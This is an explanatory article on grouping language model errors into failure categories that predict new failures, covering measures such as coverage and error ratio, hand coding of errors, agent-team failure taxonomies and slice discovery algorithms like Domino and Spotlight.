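# Grouping language model errors into failure categories that predict new failures

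## What does a failure category claim?

Error analysis is the study of the cases a model gets wrong. For a language model, it usually starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers. Running the model on the benchmark gives an accuracy score, the share of questions the model answered correctly, and a list of wrong answers. Neither shows where the model will fail next, which is what matters to anyone who plans to use or repair it. So researchers sort the errors into groups with names such as "fails on date intervals", hoping that the names will also describe future errors.

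An average success rate can hide large differences between kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is a study of the coding agents (language models that use tools to do work in many steps) inside the company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help, but 79% of the checks on training runs and only a quarter of the complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. Anyone who planned around the 46% would misjudge both kinds of work, even though the person assigning a task knows which kind it is beforehand. Researchers built Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a method that rates tasks by the abilities they demand, because benchmark scores don't explain failures or reliably predict results on new tasks.

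The *target model* is the model whose errors someone is studying. An *error* is an input for which a human or automatic grader judged the target model's output wrong. A *failure category* is a named group of errors with a description meant to cover further cases. A description such as "fails on date intervals" is therefore a claim about questions the model has not yet seen.

A category also needs a *membership rule*, the test that a person or a program applies to decide whether a case belongs. A description is often too loose to serve as one. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an error-analysis tool of the same name, gives the example of "the model is bad on long questions", where "long" needs a threshold such as "longer than 20 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the study's participants tried to rebuild one error group from its description in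 a published analysis, their groups held from 13.8% to 45.2% of all the model's errors.

A *slice* is a subset of a dataset whose members share a property, whether or not the model answers them correctly. An *error slice* is one on which the model does worse than average, and *slice discovery* is an automatic search for error slices that nobody specified in advance. The *discovery set* is the data used to form a category, and *fresh inputs* are inputs not used to form it. *Predictive validity* is how well a category fixed in advance predicts where the model fails on fresh inputs.

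### A worked example

Suppose the target model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, an accuracy of 80%. Someone reading the 200 errors notices questions such as "How many days are there from 20 February to 10 March 2024?" The answer is 19, but the model skipped 29 February and gave 18. They name the category "date intervals that cross a leap day", go back to all 1,000 questions and find 50 that fit, 30 of which the model got wrong.

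| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap-day intervals | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| All other questions | 170 | 780 | 950 |
| All questions | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

These counts are enough for four measures.

| Measure | Formula | Leap-day category |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | wrong answers in the category ÷ all questions in the category | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |
| Coverage | wrong answers in the category ÷ all wrong answers | 30 ÷ 200 = 15% |
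| Error ratio | wrong answers in the category ÷ right answers in the category | 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 |
| Accuracy gap | accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the category | 80% − 40% = 40 points |

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) proposes coverage and the error ratio, and reports a user study on teaching people where a model is weak. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera et al., 2023) uses the accuracy gap to check people's guesses about an image model.

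An error ratio of r corresponds to an error rate of r ÷ (1 + r), so a ratio of 1.5 is an error rate of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. For the whole set of 1,000 questions, the ratio is 200 ÷ 800, or 0.25. Stringham and colleagues judged that a group warrants a warning once its ratio reaches 0.5 (one wrong answer in three), but noted that in medical diagnosis even 0.33 (one in four) might warrant one.

Coverage has to be reported with the error ratio because either is easy to inflate alone. A category called "complex problem solving" could include most of the 200 errors but also several hundred correct answers, so it wouldn't give users a useful warning. A category of three questions, all answered incorrectly, has an infinite error ratio but covers only 1.5% of the errors.

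Both measures also don't account for how the model does elsewhere. On the mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, Stringham and colleagues found that every subject exceeded 0.5 for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and that the subjects together covered all of its errors there. This result describes mathematics as a whole and doesn't single out any subject. The accuracy gap corrects for this if it is measured against the model's accuracy on all the same mathematics questions, because a group on which the model does no better or worse than overall then has a gap of zero. Johnson and colleagues counted a guess as correct only if the gap passed a threshold, which was 20 points in their main analysis. The gap for the leap-day category is well above that.

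Fifty questions is a small sample, though. Thirty wrong answers out of 50 are compatible with error rates from about 46% to 72% (a 95% confidence interval). Even the lower end is well above the model's overall error rate of 20%.

### What a list of errors leaves out

The reader in the example had to go back to all 1,000 questions. The 200 errors alone would have shown 30 leap-day questions, hence a coverage of 15%, and nothing more. Suppose the benchmark had held 600 leap-day questions instead of 50, with the same 30 wrong. The list of errors would look identical and the coverage would still be 15%, but the error rate would be 5%, a quarter of the model's average, and the supposed weakness would be a strength. The quantities fit together like this:

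error rate in the category = coverage × overall error rate ÷ the category's share of all questions

For the leap-day category, that is 0.15 × 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 0.60. The coverage comes from the list of errors, and the overall error rate comes from the benchmark score. To get the category's share of all questions, someone must also apply the membership rule to the questions the model got right.

Wu and colleagues found a real case in BiDAF, a 2016 reading-comprehension model that answers questions by selecting text from a Wikipedia paragraph. Four of their ten study participants suspected that the model could identify the type of answer needed but was thrown off by distractors, meaning other things of the same type in the paragraph. Asked who composed a theme tune, for example, it would pick a different person. In fact, distractors made almost no difference to the model's accuracy. It gave exactly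 the right answer to 68% of all questions, to 80% of those whose answer was an entity such as a person or a date, and to 79% of those entity questions where a distractor was also present. A search did find 192 errors that fit the participants' description, 5.7% of all the model's errors, which could look like confirmation without the accuracy figures. The participants who had suspected distractors dropped or revised the idea after building similar groups of questions themselves.

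Wu and colleagues replaced the distracting phrase in each of the 192 passages with a meaningless symbol, and the model switched to the right answer in 91 of them. So distractors caused many of these errors, but they predicted new errors poorly because the model usually answered correctly when a distractor was present.

### Input-defined and output-defined categories

The leap-day category is *input-defined*: anyone can decide whether a question belongs before the model answers. An *output-defined* category describes what is wrong with the answer, so only errors can belong to it. Suppose a reader labels 60 of the 200 errors "arithmetic slips". The category's coverage is 30%, twice that of the leap-day category, and its error rate is 60 out of 60. The error rate would be 100% for any model, because the category contains only errors by definition. Nobody can tell whether a new question belongs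 until the answer has been graded, so the label can't help predict which questions the model will get wrong, though it may help predict what kind of mistake an error will be.

Several recent studies of language models build output-defined categories. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) derived 17 categories, including "Computation Error" and "Missing Required Element", from a sample of about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets. In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define a failure mode as a subset of the failures whose members share how the model fails "rather than merely what the input is about".

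Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that a wrong answer to a question on differential equations may come from misreading the question, miscalculating or applying the wrong axiom. A count of failures by topic lumps these causes together, but someone repairing the model needs to tell them apart. An output-defined category may well be more useful for repair, but to predict new failures it must be linked to a kind of input.

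In the example, a reader could look for that link by marking every question that requires multiplying two three-digit numbers. Suppose there are 120 such questions, and 45 of the 60 slips occurred on them. The slip rate is then 37.5% on those questions and 1.7% (15 out of 880) on the rest, so the category "slips when multiplying three-digit numbers" can be used to predict errors on new questions. If the slip rate were instead about 6% on every kind of question, calling the errors slips would still be correct, but it wouldn't help predict which questions would produce new ones.

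Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, test explanations of an agent's errors by checking whether the errors recur in new tasks. Each explanation records the mistaken action separately from its trigger, the condition in the task under which the mistake arises. A language model then builds new tasks that keep the trigger but change the surroundings, such as the subject or the file format, and the same agent attempts them. For instance, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but stopped without saving the report, a new task might have it query a database and save the result. Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 94 got the required minimum of three new tasks. For 48 of these, the error recurred in no new task. For 20, it recurred in at least two thirds of them, which was the criterion for a real habit of the agent. The individual verdicts are rough because they can rest on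 as few as three tasks, but about half of these explanations had no support in new tasks, even though each was written with the full record of the failure at hand.

A statistical model can also link outputs to inputs without anyone naming a trigger. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. GPT-5 was shown the wrong answers and sorted the errors into 12 categories, such as counting and spatial relation. A small neural network then predicted the category from the image and question alone, and its top two guesses included the right one 73% to 78% of the time. Guessing was easier because some categories are far more common than others. On macro-F1, a score out of 1 that gives every category equal weight, the network reached only 0.30 to 0.47. The kind of mistake therefore depends on the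 input to some degree, but the network doesn't give people a rule they can read and apply.

### Embeddings, clusters, judge models and kappa

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can treat each error as a point in space and measure the distance between errors. An embedding of the question alone tends to group errors by topic, so in ProbeLLM, Huang and colleagues add a description of the mistake to the text before computing the embedding.

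A *cluster* is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest. A clustering algorithm finds these groups without using labels. A cluster becomes a category only when a person or a language model describes what its members share, and that description may be wrong.

A *judge model* is a language model that grades answers or assigns categories in place of a person. It can introduce mistakes into an analysis by misjudging which outputs are errors or by putting an error in the wrong category.

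*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportions of labels but assigned them at random. Suppose two raters sort the 200 errors into arithmetic slips and everything else. Each labels 60 as slips, and they give the same label to 158 errors, or 79%. By chance, both would choose "slip" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and "other" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, for a total of 58%. Kappa is (0.79 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.5, halfway between chance level (0) and perfect agreement (1). The 79% sounds better than it is, because only 39 of the 60 errors each rater labels as slips are also labeled as slips by the other.

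### Three ways a category can fail

Raters who apply the same description may disagree about what belongs in a category, and the category then has no settled error rate to base predictions on. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, compared a judge model with native speakers on 179 answers to mathematics problems in eleven languages. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.932 on whether an answer was correct, but 0.093 on whether a wrong answer showed "compositional collapse", in which the model notices a required part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Much of the disagreement came from differences in instructions. When Beesetty gave the judge model the wording that the human raters had used, its agreement with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636.

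A category's error rate may fall on fresh inputs, because people notice categories whose error rates look high, and some rates look high by luck. If a model has a true error rate of 20% on each of 100 kinds of question and is tested on 50 questions of each kind, on average one or two kinds will show 17 or more errors, a rate of at least 34%. A search for weak spots will pick out those kinds, but their error rates will drop back to about 20% on fresh questions. The leap-day category had 30 errors out of 50, which is far too many to be luck of this sort, but the 60% rate was measured only on the discovery set. To test it, someone has to settle the membership rule, collect new leap-day questions and count the errors again.

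Finally, the category may not apply to other data or other models. A payroll office's questions about leap days will be worded differently from a benchmark's, and another model may handle both without trouble. Stringham and colleagues applied their cutoff of 0.5 to MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems grouped by the skill each one requires. Five skills crossed the cutoff for GPT-3.5-turbo, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one skill crossed it for GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, and that skill accounted for 11.2% of its errors. By this cutoff, at least four of the five warnings written for the older model would not have applied to the newer one.

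## How do people build categories by reading errors?

The most direct way to form failure categories is to read errors and write down what went wrong. Researchers call this hand coding, where a "code" is a short label attached to a piece of text. The term comes from grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published in 1967. It builds a theory from interviews and field notes instead of collecting data to test a hypothesis. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) applied the method in the usual way to transcripts of sessions with nine software practitioners. They coded single sentences, grouped each person's codes into themes and then merged the themes across people. The same steps work on a model's wrong answers.

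### Coding six errors

The reader starts with a random sample of the errors because benchmarks often keep similar questions together, so the first hundred errors may all be of one kind. Suppose the sample includes these six errors.

| | Question | Right answer | Model's answer | Reader's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many days are there from 25 February to 3 March 2028? | 7 | 6 | Skips 29 February |
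| 2 | A course runs from 4 to 9 May, including both days. How many days is that? | 6 | 5 | Doesn't count the first day |
| 3 | What date is 30 days after 15 January 2023? | 14 February | 15 February | Treats January as having 30 days |
| 4 | A train leaves at 22:40 and arrives at 01:15. How long is the journey? | 2 h 35 min | 21 h 25 min | Subtracts as if both times were on the same day |
| 5 | A museum opens from Tuesday to Sunday. How many days a week is it open? | 6 | 5 | Leaves out one end of the range |
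| 6 | Which is longer, the Rhine or the Seine? Give only the name. | Rhine | A paragraph concluding that it is the Rhine | Right river, ignores the requested format |

Writing the notes in the last column is called *open coding*. The reader looks at one error at a time and describes the problem in plain words, without trying to fit it into a category.

*Axial coding* merges the notes into categories. Errors 1 and 3 both involve a wrong month length, and errors 2 and 5 both leave out one end of a range. Errors 4 and 6 stand alone for now. Another reader might group 1, 3 and 4 as "intervals that cross a boundary", such as the end of a month or midnight. Both groupings fit the six errors, but only the boundary category predicts trouble with "How many months are there from November 2023 to February 2024?", which crosses the end of a year but doesn't depend on the length of any month. In the version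 that Strauss later taught with Juliet Corbin, axial coding also includes asking under what conditions a category arises, which for model errors means asking which inputs trigger it.

The reader then writes a definition with an example and an exclusion. For errors 2 and 5, it could be: "The question asks how many days a range contains, and both ends count. Example: a course from 4 to 9 May, including both days. Exclude questions about the time between two dates, such as error 1." Unlike the notes, which described the answers, this definition describes only the question, so the category is now input-defined.

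After that, the reader goes through more errors, adjusting the categories, and stops when new errors no longer lead to new categories. Grounded theorists call this point *saturation*, and it is easy to declare too early. If a category makes up 5% of all errors, a run of 20 errors will contain no errors from that category 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20).

In the last step, someone uses the finished definitions to label all the errors, including those read at the start, when the definitions were different. They also apply any categories defined by the input to the correct answers.

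### MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used grounded theory to study teams of language model agents, in which, for example, one agent writes a program and another checks it. Six expert annotators read traces, the full records of what the agents wrote and did during a task, from seven such systems and more than 200 tasks. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes, such as repeating a finished step or losing the conversation history. They fall under three headings: the design of the system, misalignment between agents, and checking of the work. The NeurIPS version of the paper reports that the taxonomy was built from 150 traces, and adds a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated ones.

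Three annotators separately labeled the same five traces using the first version of the definitions and agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.24. They discussed the disagreements and rewrote definitions, split some modes, merged others, and added and deleted modes until they agreed on all five traces. They then labeled five new traces and reached 0.92, and five more with the same definitions and reached 0.84. They were right to use new traces, because they had discussed the first five at length and would have agreed on them under almost any wording. Still, ten traces is a small sample. For comparison, in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), two experts labeled 330 cases with an open-coded taxonomy of failures in medical agent teams, and their kappa averaged 0.76.

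Cemri and colleagues also applied MAST to two systems that had not been used to build it, and agreement between raters was high (kappa = 0.79). The definitions were therefore usable outside the systems they came from, which many taxonomies are never tested for. This agreement shows that raters could recognize the same failures in a new system, but they may not have known beforehand which ones to expect.

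*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three failures of teams of forecasting agents with MAST. In one, the agents' criticism of each other suppressed a correct minority view, which fits MAST's heading for misalignment between agents. In another, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence passed to them had any substance, which fits the heading for checking. In the third, the agents drifted to the midpoint of their estimates, and no single MAST mode fits well. The paper concludes that predicting the likely failure mode from a team's configuration "appears feasible", but three cases are weak evidence for this.

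MAST also reflects the kind of system its traces came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their own private information. Three MAST modes (losing the conversation history, resetting the conversation and repeating steps) don't arise there, because they can occur only when agents share one process. Some other failures in these teams have no MAST counterpart.

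### Seeding a taxonomy on one model

A taxonomy can be tied to a model in the same way. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, tested six models on Cangjie, a programming language released in 2024 for Huawei's HarmonyOS. Their benchmark, CangjieBench, has 248 programming tasks, which the models attempted with five methods, from a bare prompt to an agent that reads documentation and runs the compiler. (The compiler is the program that translates source code into something a computer can run, and it rejects code that breaks the language's rules.)

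The first author open-coded 788 failed programs that GPT-5 had written from descriptions in words. These were all of its failures of this kind, since its failure rates under the five methods add up to 317.8%, and 317.8% of 248 tasks is 788. The author grouped programs with similar faults, then merged and split the groups until every large cluster had a label. This produced six categories, including syntax borrowed from another language, calls to library functions that don't exist, and programs that run but produce wrong results. The team added a seventh for programs that ran out of time.

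Two judge models from different companies then labeled the same 788 programs and matched the manual labels on almost all of them, so Cheng and colleagues had them label all 10,941 failures by the six models. The judges agreed with each other almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.989 and 0.981 on the two halves of the data.

Cheng and colleagues started with GPT-5's failures, which was sensible because they were the most varied. The weaker models failed almost entirely on foreign syntax, so a taxonomy seeded on one of them might have had one big category and a few small ones. But a failure that only the other models make would have no category of its own. The judges had to give every program exactly one of the seven labels, so they would have filed such a failure under the nearest one. Both judges would probably have chosen the same label, since they worked from the same list, so high agreement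 between them can't rule out a missing category. Cheng and colleagues did check that the categories were exhaustive and didn't overlap, but only on the 788 programs that the categories came from. Reading a hundred failures by another model without the list in hand would be a better check and wouldn't take long.

*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, ran teams built on different language models and found that each model had its own pattern of failures. So a category list seeded with one model's errors may well be too fine where that model fails often and too coarse everywhere else.

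Another limit of CangjieBench's labels is that they record only the first failure observed, so a syntax error can hide whatever else is wrong with a program. With a bare prompt, 12.4% of the 1,414 failures on tasks described in words were bad library calls, or about 175. When the prompt included a short guide to Cangjie's syntax, total failures fell to 944, but 34.6% of them, or about 327, were bad library calls. The guide probably let many programs get far enough for those mistakes to show, rather than making the models worse at using the library. Anyone who had ranked the categories by coverage under the bare prompt would have badly underestimated how many bad library calls remained after the syntax was fixed.

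Reading the programs revealed a cause of failure that few people would have listed in advance and that a table of scores by topic would have hidden. With the syntax guide, about 9% to 10% of failures occurred because the program redefined something that already existed. Typically, it declared its own main function, the starting point of a program, when the test program already had one. This almost never happened with the bare prompt. These failures come partly from the way the benchmark runs its tests, so a developer using the same model outside the benchmark might never see them.

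### Criteria drift

In practice, readers change their idea of what counts as an error as well as their categories. Shankar and colleagues noticed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output. Most of the nine practitioners in the study worked on a task in which GPT-3.5-turbo had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. They graded outputs as good or bad and wrote down their criteria.

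People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also leads them to change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. In their study, the same five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output and also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how common such outputs were, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. The same output could therefore count as an error at the start of a session and as acceptable by the end.

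Participants also hadn't planned for hashtags, and they disagreed about whether the model could list Nike as an entity when a tweet contained "#Nike". One said no, and another said yes, as long as the hash sign was removed. A third, wondering about the same thing, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Someone writing criteria in advance would probably have missed the question, which is a good reason to read outputs first.

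The participants had at most 40 minutes, so the study doesn't show whether their criteria would settle down with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt they would, because the participants were adapting their criteria to this particular model's outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs to adapt to. The researchers compare the participants to teachers who adjust a marking scheme as they see more students' work and then go back to regrade.

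Error analysis also requires going back to relabel every output once the definitions are final, including deciding again which ones are errors. Keeping new grades consistent with old ones isn't enough. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier grades, without believing it was bad. After relabeling, the definitions must stay fixed during any test on fresh inputs, or a reader can make a failed prediction look correct by adjusting them, perhaps without noticing.

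### Errudite and the case for precise queries

Wu and colleagues had already made a broader case against hand coding in 2019. They looked at ten published error analyses and found that each was based on reading 50 to 200 errors, 85.5 on average, often less than 5% of the errors available. In a sample of 85 errors, there is an 18% chance of missing a category that accounts for 2% of all errors, and a category that accounts for 10% could easily come out at anything from 4% to 16%.

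The small samples also usually contained only errors, which is still common. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds its taxonomy only from runs that ended in a wrong answer, to follow how a mistake spreads as agents discuss a problem. That is reasonable for its purpose, but the same communication failures may be just as frequent in runs that ended in a correct answer.

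The categories also depended on who was reading. The error group that the study's participants rebuilt in such different sizes was "imprecise answer boundaries", where the model selected slightly too much or too little text. Participants rated the accuracy of their versions at 4.8 out of 5. Two of them were sure they had reproduced the original category, but they used different rules. One allowed the selection to be off by up to two tokens (roughly, words) at either end, which covered 22.1% of the errors. The other required a score above 0.7 for overlap with the right answer, which covered 13.8%.

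Wu and colleagues drew three principles from this. A hypothesis about errors should be precise enough for a computer to apply, it should be run over all the data including the right answers, and it should be tested by changing the inputs. Their tool, Errudite, has a query language for the purpose. The query for the distractor hypothesis has four conditions:

- the right answer is an entity, such as a person or a date;
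- the paragraph contains other entities of the same type;
- the model's answer is also of that type;
- the model's answer is wrong.

Only the first two conditions can be checked before the model answers. The model gave exactly right answers to 88% of the questions that met the first three conditions, and the fourth condition excludes all of those answers.

The last principle deals with causes. After Wu and colleagues replaced the distractor with a symbol, the model still made some of the errors. In 56 of them it gave a different wrong answer, nearly always another distractor. In the other 45 it selected the same stretch of text, now containing the symbol, so something other than the distractor must have caused those errors. Reading the errors would not have distinguished these 45 from the rest.

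*iSEA* (2022) objects that a query requires the user to have a hypothesis already. The criticism is fair, but it is more a reason to read errors before writing queries than a reason to drop queries. Nobody could have written a query for duplicate main functions before seeing an example. Some categories are also hard to write as queries. "Paraphrase" was a standard label in published analyses of reading-comprehension models, yet some of the participants took it to mean that the question and the relevant sentence say the same thing in different words, while others took it to mean that the model's answer was a reworded version of the right one. They rated the query written for it only 3.1 out of 5. Trying to write the query revealed that the label was already vague.

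Newer studies test causes by writing new questions instead of deleting words. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to sort 5,808 wrong answers by three Korean language models into knowledge failures and application failures. In a knowledge failure, the model gets a fact wrong or never brings up the rule it needs. In an application failure, it has the right rule but misapplies it. Application failures made up 21.1% of the errors on questions that need only recall and 36.6% to 44.0% on questions that need more than recall. These questions also differed in the knowledge they required, which could have contributed to the gap. *KLEAR* therefore generated harder questions that rely on the same knowledge as existing ones, and in this matched set the share of application failures rose from 37.3% to 76.9%. Such failures persisted even when the models received the necessary knowledge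 along with the question. The size of the increase is less certain than its direction, because the required knowledge stayed the same but the study kept only new questions that a weaker model answered wrongly.

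## How do clustering algorithms group errors?

Slice discovery methods search the whole dataset for patterns, while hand coding finds only those a reader notices. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), the methods covered only a few narrow text tasks, such as sentiment analysis.

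In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced a method of the same name. Their tutorial, *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, applies it to a standard classifier that made 155 errors when picking out cars among 50,000 photographs.

1. *Embed.* CLIP, a model that learned from pictures paired with text, turns every photograph into an embedding, including those the classifier got right.
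2. *Group.* An algorithm gathers photographs that have similar embeddings and on which the classifier behaved similarly.
3. *Rank.* The groups in which the predictions differ most from the right labels go to the top.
4. *Inspect.* A person looks through the top groups for something their members share.

The groups included car interiors, cars driving off-road, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. The images in another group had nothing visible in common. Several of the 155 errors looked like mistakes in the dataset, which had labeled pictures of cars as something else. Which groups matter depends on the use. SAIL Blog's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* points out that a sports broadcaster would care a lot about missed racing cars, while a maker of self-driving cars might not mind missed interiors.

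### Domino's mixture model

Domino forms its groups with a *mixture model*, which assumes that every example comes from one of a fixed number of groups and estimates the groups and their members together. Each group has a share of the dataset, an average embedding and a spread around that average. It also has two sets of proportions: how common each class is among the right labels, and how common it is among the classifier's predictions. An example fits a group well if its embedding is close to the average and its label and prediction are common there:

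fit of example i to group j = P(group j) × P(embedding i | group j) × P(label i | group j)^γ × P(prediction i | group j)^γ

Domino computes a log-likelihood by adding up each example's fit over all groups, taking the logarithm, and summing the logarithms over all examples. A standard algorithm, expectation-maximization, raises the log-likelihood by alternately calculating how strongly each example belongs to each group and what each group looks like given its current members.

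The exponent γ sets how much weight the labels and predictions get relative to the embedding. Suppose a bird classifier wrongly predicts a bird in a photograph of empty sky. Groups A and B are equally large, and both consist mostly of photographs without birds. The classifier predicts a bird in 10% of group A and 90% of group B, so the error should go to B. But each of the embedding's 128 numbers fits group A 10% better. Multiplied together, these differences favor A by about 200,000 to 1 (1.1 to the power of 128).

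| γ | Odds from the embedding | Odds from the prediction | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 to 1 for A | none | 200,000 to 1 for A |
| 1 | 200,000 to 1 for A | 9 to 1 for B | 22,000 to 1 for A |
| 10 | 200,000 to 1 for A | 3.5 billion to 1 for B | 17,500 to 1 for B |

When γ is 0, Domino clusters by content alone, and its groups mix right and wrong predictions. When γ is very high, content hardly matters, and the groups approach the cells of the *confusion matrix*, a table that counts each combination of correct label and prediction. All photographs wrongly classified as birds then end up together, whatever they show. Eyuboglu and colleagues used a γ of 10 in their tests and 40 for the cars in their tutorial. They advise lowering γ when the groups look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does well on them.

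Domino starts each group from one cell of the confusion matrix, adding a little random noise so that groups from the same cell can diverge. Mixture models often start from the clusters found by k-means, a simpler algorithm, but in Domino this produced groups that mixed too many kinds of result.

Domino fits 25 groups and returns those where the class proportions in the labels differ most, in total, from those in the predictions. This ranking can differ from a ranking by error rate. A group of ten missed birds and ten false reports of birds would score zero, because half its labels and half its predictions are "bird", even though all 20 predictions are wrong. Domino is designed for groups that contain one type of error.

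### Spotlight and PlaneSpot

Spotlight looks for a single region where the model does badly, whereas Domino divides up the whole dataset. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) measured errors by their loss, which rises as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Each example's weight is 1 at the center of the region and falls to 0 at its edge. The algorithm moves and resizes the region to maximize the weighted average loss. Without a limit, the region would shrink onto the few worst examples, so it has a minimum size of 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for text. To find another region, the algorithm reduces the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

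On 20,000 Amazon reviews, the first region Spotlight found in a sentiment classifier consisted of Spanish reviews. The classifier had been trained only on English sentences and consistently labeled the Spanish reviews negative, so it presumably got the favorable ones wrong and the unfavorable ones right. Sorting the reviews by loss wouldn't have revealed this, because almost all the reviews with the highest losses had star ratings that contradicted their text.

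Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, proposed PlaneSpot, which compresses the classifier's internal representation of each image to two numbers. It adds the classifier's confidence in the right class and fits an ordinary mixture model to all three numbers. With so few numbers, the confidence still affects the grouping, whereas a prediction can have little effect among 128 dimensions. PlaneSpot ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors, so tiny groups don't rank high on error rate alone. The leap-day category, with 30 errors in 50 questions, would score 0.6 × 30 = 18, while a group of three questions, all answered wrongly, would score 3.

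### Tests with planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers plant known weaknesses in models to measure how many a method misses. In one test of Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues selected celebrity photographs so that people with glasses usually wore neckties, then trained a classifier to detect neckties. It correctly classified about 99% of all people without neckties, but only about half of those who wore glasses. Domino received the photographs and predictions without any information about glasses. It returned a group whose ten strongest members all showed people with glasses and no necktie.

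They built 1,235 such tests: 984 with everyday photographs, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. Some planted slices were rare in the training data, some had many wrong training labels, and some broke a correlation, such as people wearing glasses but no tie when the two usually appear together. Domino recovered a slice if enough of the strongest members of one of its groups belonged to that slice. It recovered 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

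Correlation slices made up 706 of the 1,235 tests. In photographs, Domino did worse on these than a baseline that lists the cells of the confusion matrix. This may be because the errors in a single cell can already match the planted slice, as in the necktie example if nearly everyone wrongly reported as wearing a tie has glasses. Domino did better than the other methods on rare and mislabeled slices, where an average of 64% of the ten strongest members belonged to the planted slice, about twice the figure for the next-best method.

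Researchers can use planted slices to measure how often a method misses a known weakness and to find which design misses fewest, but not to tell whether the method's other groups are real, because a trained classifier also has weaknesses that nobody planted. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore ran further tests with simulated predictions, in which errors outside the slice were random. The planted slices also came from attributes already annotated, such as glasses, whereas slice discovery is meant for attributes that nobody thought to annotate. Checking ten members of a group also gives little information about the rest of the group or how much of the slice it contains.

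Plumb and colleagues used stricter tests. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained classifiers to fail on chosen slices, such as pictures with a square and a circle. To find a slice, a method had to return groups that lay mostly inside it and together covered most of it. The threshold for both requirements was 80% for the generated shapes and 50% for photographs. Even with the lower threshold, all the methods found far fewer slices in photographs.

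| Method | Planted slices found, generated shapes | Planted slices found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |

The success rates also fell as the number of planted slices in a classifier rose from one to three, often because a method merged two slices into one group. Real models probably have more than three weaknesses, and those weaknesses are probably milder than the planted ones. On the generated pictures, the classifiers were right about 99% of the time outside the planted slices and almost never inside them. That difference is much larger than the one for the leap-day category, which had a 60% error rate against an average of 20%.

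The choice of embedding also changed the results. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP and another general-purpose image model beat the classifier's own internal representation by nearly 15 percentage points on photographs. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, since a classifier that uses glasses to detect ties has to represent glasses. *CB-SLICE* (2026) objects that explanations based on an outside model may be wrong because that model has no connection to the classifier's internal logic. The objection is fair when the groups are used to explain why a classifier fails. But for finding inputs that people can recognize and name, the evidence favors outside embeddings, at least on ordinary photographs.

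### A benchmark for text classifiers

Hua, Jin and colleagues (2022) brought slice discovery to text in *Discover, Explain, Improve*. Their benchmark has nine datasets for tasks such as judging grammar, sentiment and whether two questions mean the same thing. The target models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models that classify text but don't write it. Hua and colleagues also proposed Edisa, a mixture model similar to Domino's. Edisa replaces the predicted class with the probability the classifier gave each class and how far those probabilities were from the right answer.

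Their main test comes close to measuring predictive validity. They formed groups on one part of the data and used them to flag likely errors in another part, without access to the correct labels. Edisa can work without those labels because it tries every label that a new example might have. The table gives the share of flagged examples that the target model got wrong, averaged over the nine datasets.

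| Target model | Edisa | Lowest confidence | Domino | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63% | 51% | 51% | 31% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 50% | 47% | 32% |
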